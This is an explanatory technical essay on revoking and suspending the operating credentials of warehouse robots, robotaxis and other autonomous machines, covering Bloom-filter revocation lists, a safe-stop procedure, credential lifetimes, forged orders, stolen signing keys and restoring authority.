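*SALT-V* (2025) proposes that roadside units broadcast signed revocation data about once a second. It compresses the list into a *Bloom filter*, which never misses a cancelled certificate but sometimes flags a valid one. For *n* cancelled certificates and a false-flag rate *p*, the filter needs

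*m* = −*n* ln *p*/(ln 2)²

bits. With 10,000 cancelled certificates and one false flag in 1,000, that is about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. If a fleet of 1,000 robots used the same filter to decide which of them must stop, it would halt about one innocent robot. A stop system should therefore check each match against the full list.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, January 2026) proposes a signed, machine-readable certificate stating where and for what purpose an AI system may operate, with any conditions, an expiry date and the certificate's revocation status. Assessors would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and approve it only if every score reached a threshold. The issuer could suspend or revoke the certificate, for example after a serious incident or if the system changed beyond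 its approved scope. Public logs would show everyone the same certificate status.

Saparning sensibly doesn't let a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. But it defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, and requires that score to be at or above the threshold. Taken literally, this would let a more dangerous system pass more easily, so the scale would have to be reversed. The enforcement is also mainly legal and financial. An operator whose certificate was revoked would lose its insurance, but someone would still have to stop its robots. Saparning suggests starting with insurers in 2026 and 2027, and reports no deployment.

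### A suspension reaches a moving robot

When the inspector's order arrives, one of the warehouse robots is holding a box at shoulder height. The manager gives the fleet one minute to stop, because the danger is not immediate. A well-designed robot would respond like this:

1. *Receive the order.* The server repeats the order until the robot confirms that it has stopped.
2. *Verify it.* The robot checks the signature, checks that the order applies to it, and checks that the order's number is higher than the last one. Without the number, an attacker could record an old "resume" order and send it again.
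3. *Finish or abandon the task.* The robot accepts no new tasks and takes six seconds to put the box on the shelf. If the order were urgent, it would stop at once and keep its grip on the box.
4. *Reach a safe state.* The robot folds its arm, drives 15 metres to a parking bay at 0.4 m/s, which takes 38 seconds, and applies its brakes. If something blocks the way, it stops where it is when the minute runs out.
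5. *Refuse to restart.* The safety controller stores the suspension in memory that survives a power cut, so nobody can clear it by switching the robot off and on.
6. *Log the event.* The robot records when it received the order and when and where it stopped, then sends the server a signed confirmation.

*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) found that a verified confirmation guarantees that a revocation has taken effect, provided the vehicle contains a device that can be trusted to erase its credentials. If a server orders 50 robots to erase their credentials and receives only 49 confirmations, the remaining robot may have stopped or may still be working out of radio range, so someone has to go and look for it.

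### Keeping the ability to stop

A suspension should remove a machine's permission to work but leave it able to stop safely. If every motor command in a car required a valid credential, and the credential expired while the car was travelling at 100 km/h, the steering would not carry out the command to pull onto the shoulder. Brakes, steering and sensors must therefore respond to safe-stop commands without a credential. The same applies to a drone until it has landed and to a humanoid until it has knelt.

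This exception needs limits on time, distance and speed. Otherwise, a suspended robotaxi could keep driving for an hour with passengers on board, on the grounds that it had not yet found a safe place to stop.

Revoking a machine's authority can also stop it from warning others. In the design by Scopelliti and colleagues, a revoked car's chip stops signing messages, so the car could not send a trusted radio warning to approaching cars if it were stranded in a traffic lane. A separate key for hazard warnings would solve this, but a malicious car could use it to report false hazards.

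### How long a credential should last

If the fiftieth robot has a ten-minute credential, it will stop when the credential expires, even if it receives no message. In the worst case, it renews the credential and loses its signal just before the company suspends the fleet, so it can work for another ten minutes. At ten passes an hour, it would pass one or two people in that time.

Shorter credentials reduce this exposure but make the fleet more dependent on the issuing service. If the service fails for longer than ten minutes, all fifty robots stop, although nothing is wrong with them. Suppose the service has 50 outages a year that last more than a minute, of which four last more than ten minutes and one lasts more than an hour. If the robots renew often enough to start each outage with nearly full credentials, the choice looks like this:

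| Credential life | Longest run after suspension | People a disconnected robot passes | Fleet halts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 0.2 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.7 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 | 1 |

A ten-minute credential is reasonable for the warehouse, where a stopped robot is usually safe and a worker can reach the missing one on foot. A robotaxi company has a stronger case for an hour, because a thousand cars looking for parking at once would be a hazard. It can also stagger the expiry times and have each car stop taking new passengers when its credential is close to expiring.

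A second issuing service would help even more. If each service had four half-hour outages a year, independently of the other, their outages would overlap only about once in 550 years. A shared power supply or cloud provider could make overlaps far more frequent.

Scopelliti and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared validity windows from 30 to 900 seconds. Short windows suit cities with reliable networks, but in rural areas they would cut off more legitimate vehicles.

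Expiry also depends on a reliable clock. If someone sets a robot's clock back an hour, the robot will accept a credential for an hour after it expires. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) describes a security chip whose clock always advances while the chip has power, so it can enforce a time-limited licence as a "dead man's switch". The clock may fall behind when the power is off, so a robot that has been off for a month should contact the issuer before it moves.

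### Forged orders and stolen keys

California's law allows geofencing messages to be sent by "commonly available communication methods" and does not mention digital signatures, so someone impersonating a fire officer could try to clear robotaxis from a whole district. When an official asks to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information, and it could use that time to register telephone numbers and issue codes or signing keys. If a message still looks doubtful, the company should usually obey it first and then call to verify it, because ignoring a real fire is worse than avoiding a few streets for ten minutes. But it should call before acting on an order to leave an entire city.

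Signatures don't help if an attacker steals the issuer's private key. The thief could stop every machine, or keep renewing the credentials of suspended ones. The issuer can store the key in hardware that signs orders but never releases the key, and require a second person's approval for any order that affects many machines. A log outside the issuer's control would help a regulator notice unauthorised orders. The issuer also needs an offline backup key to replace a stolen one quickly. If the issuer had to shut down the service instead, a fleet with ten-minute credentials would halt within ten minutes.

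A stop command that only triggers the machine's own tested safe stop can also limit the damage. A thief could use it to obstruct traffic but could not make a car brake hard at a chosen spot.

Attackers may also block a genuine order to withdraw authority. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) described an early design that included a signed "kill" command for a car's security module. If an attacker controlled the connection, the design used revocation lists as a fallback. For a robot, the equivalent fallback is a credential that expires.

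### Restoring authority

In a warehouse, a false "resume" order is usually more dangerous than a false "stop", so one manager's approval could be enough to stop the robots, but restarting them should require approval from two. Scopelliti and colleagues similarly let a revoked vehicle return only with the infrastructure's authorisation, for example after a reset and re-enrolment.

Once the inspector lifts the order, the new credential should name the corrected software version, so that any robot without the update stays suspended. A worker then manually resets each robot on site, as after an emergency stop.

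Robots that stopped only because the issuing service failed don't need all this. They can renew their credentials when the service returns and resume after the usual checks that nobody is in the way. Each robot must therefore store the reason it stopped, and a suspension must take priority over an expired credential. Otherwise a suspended robot could start operating again after the next outage.
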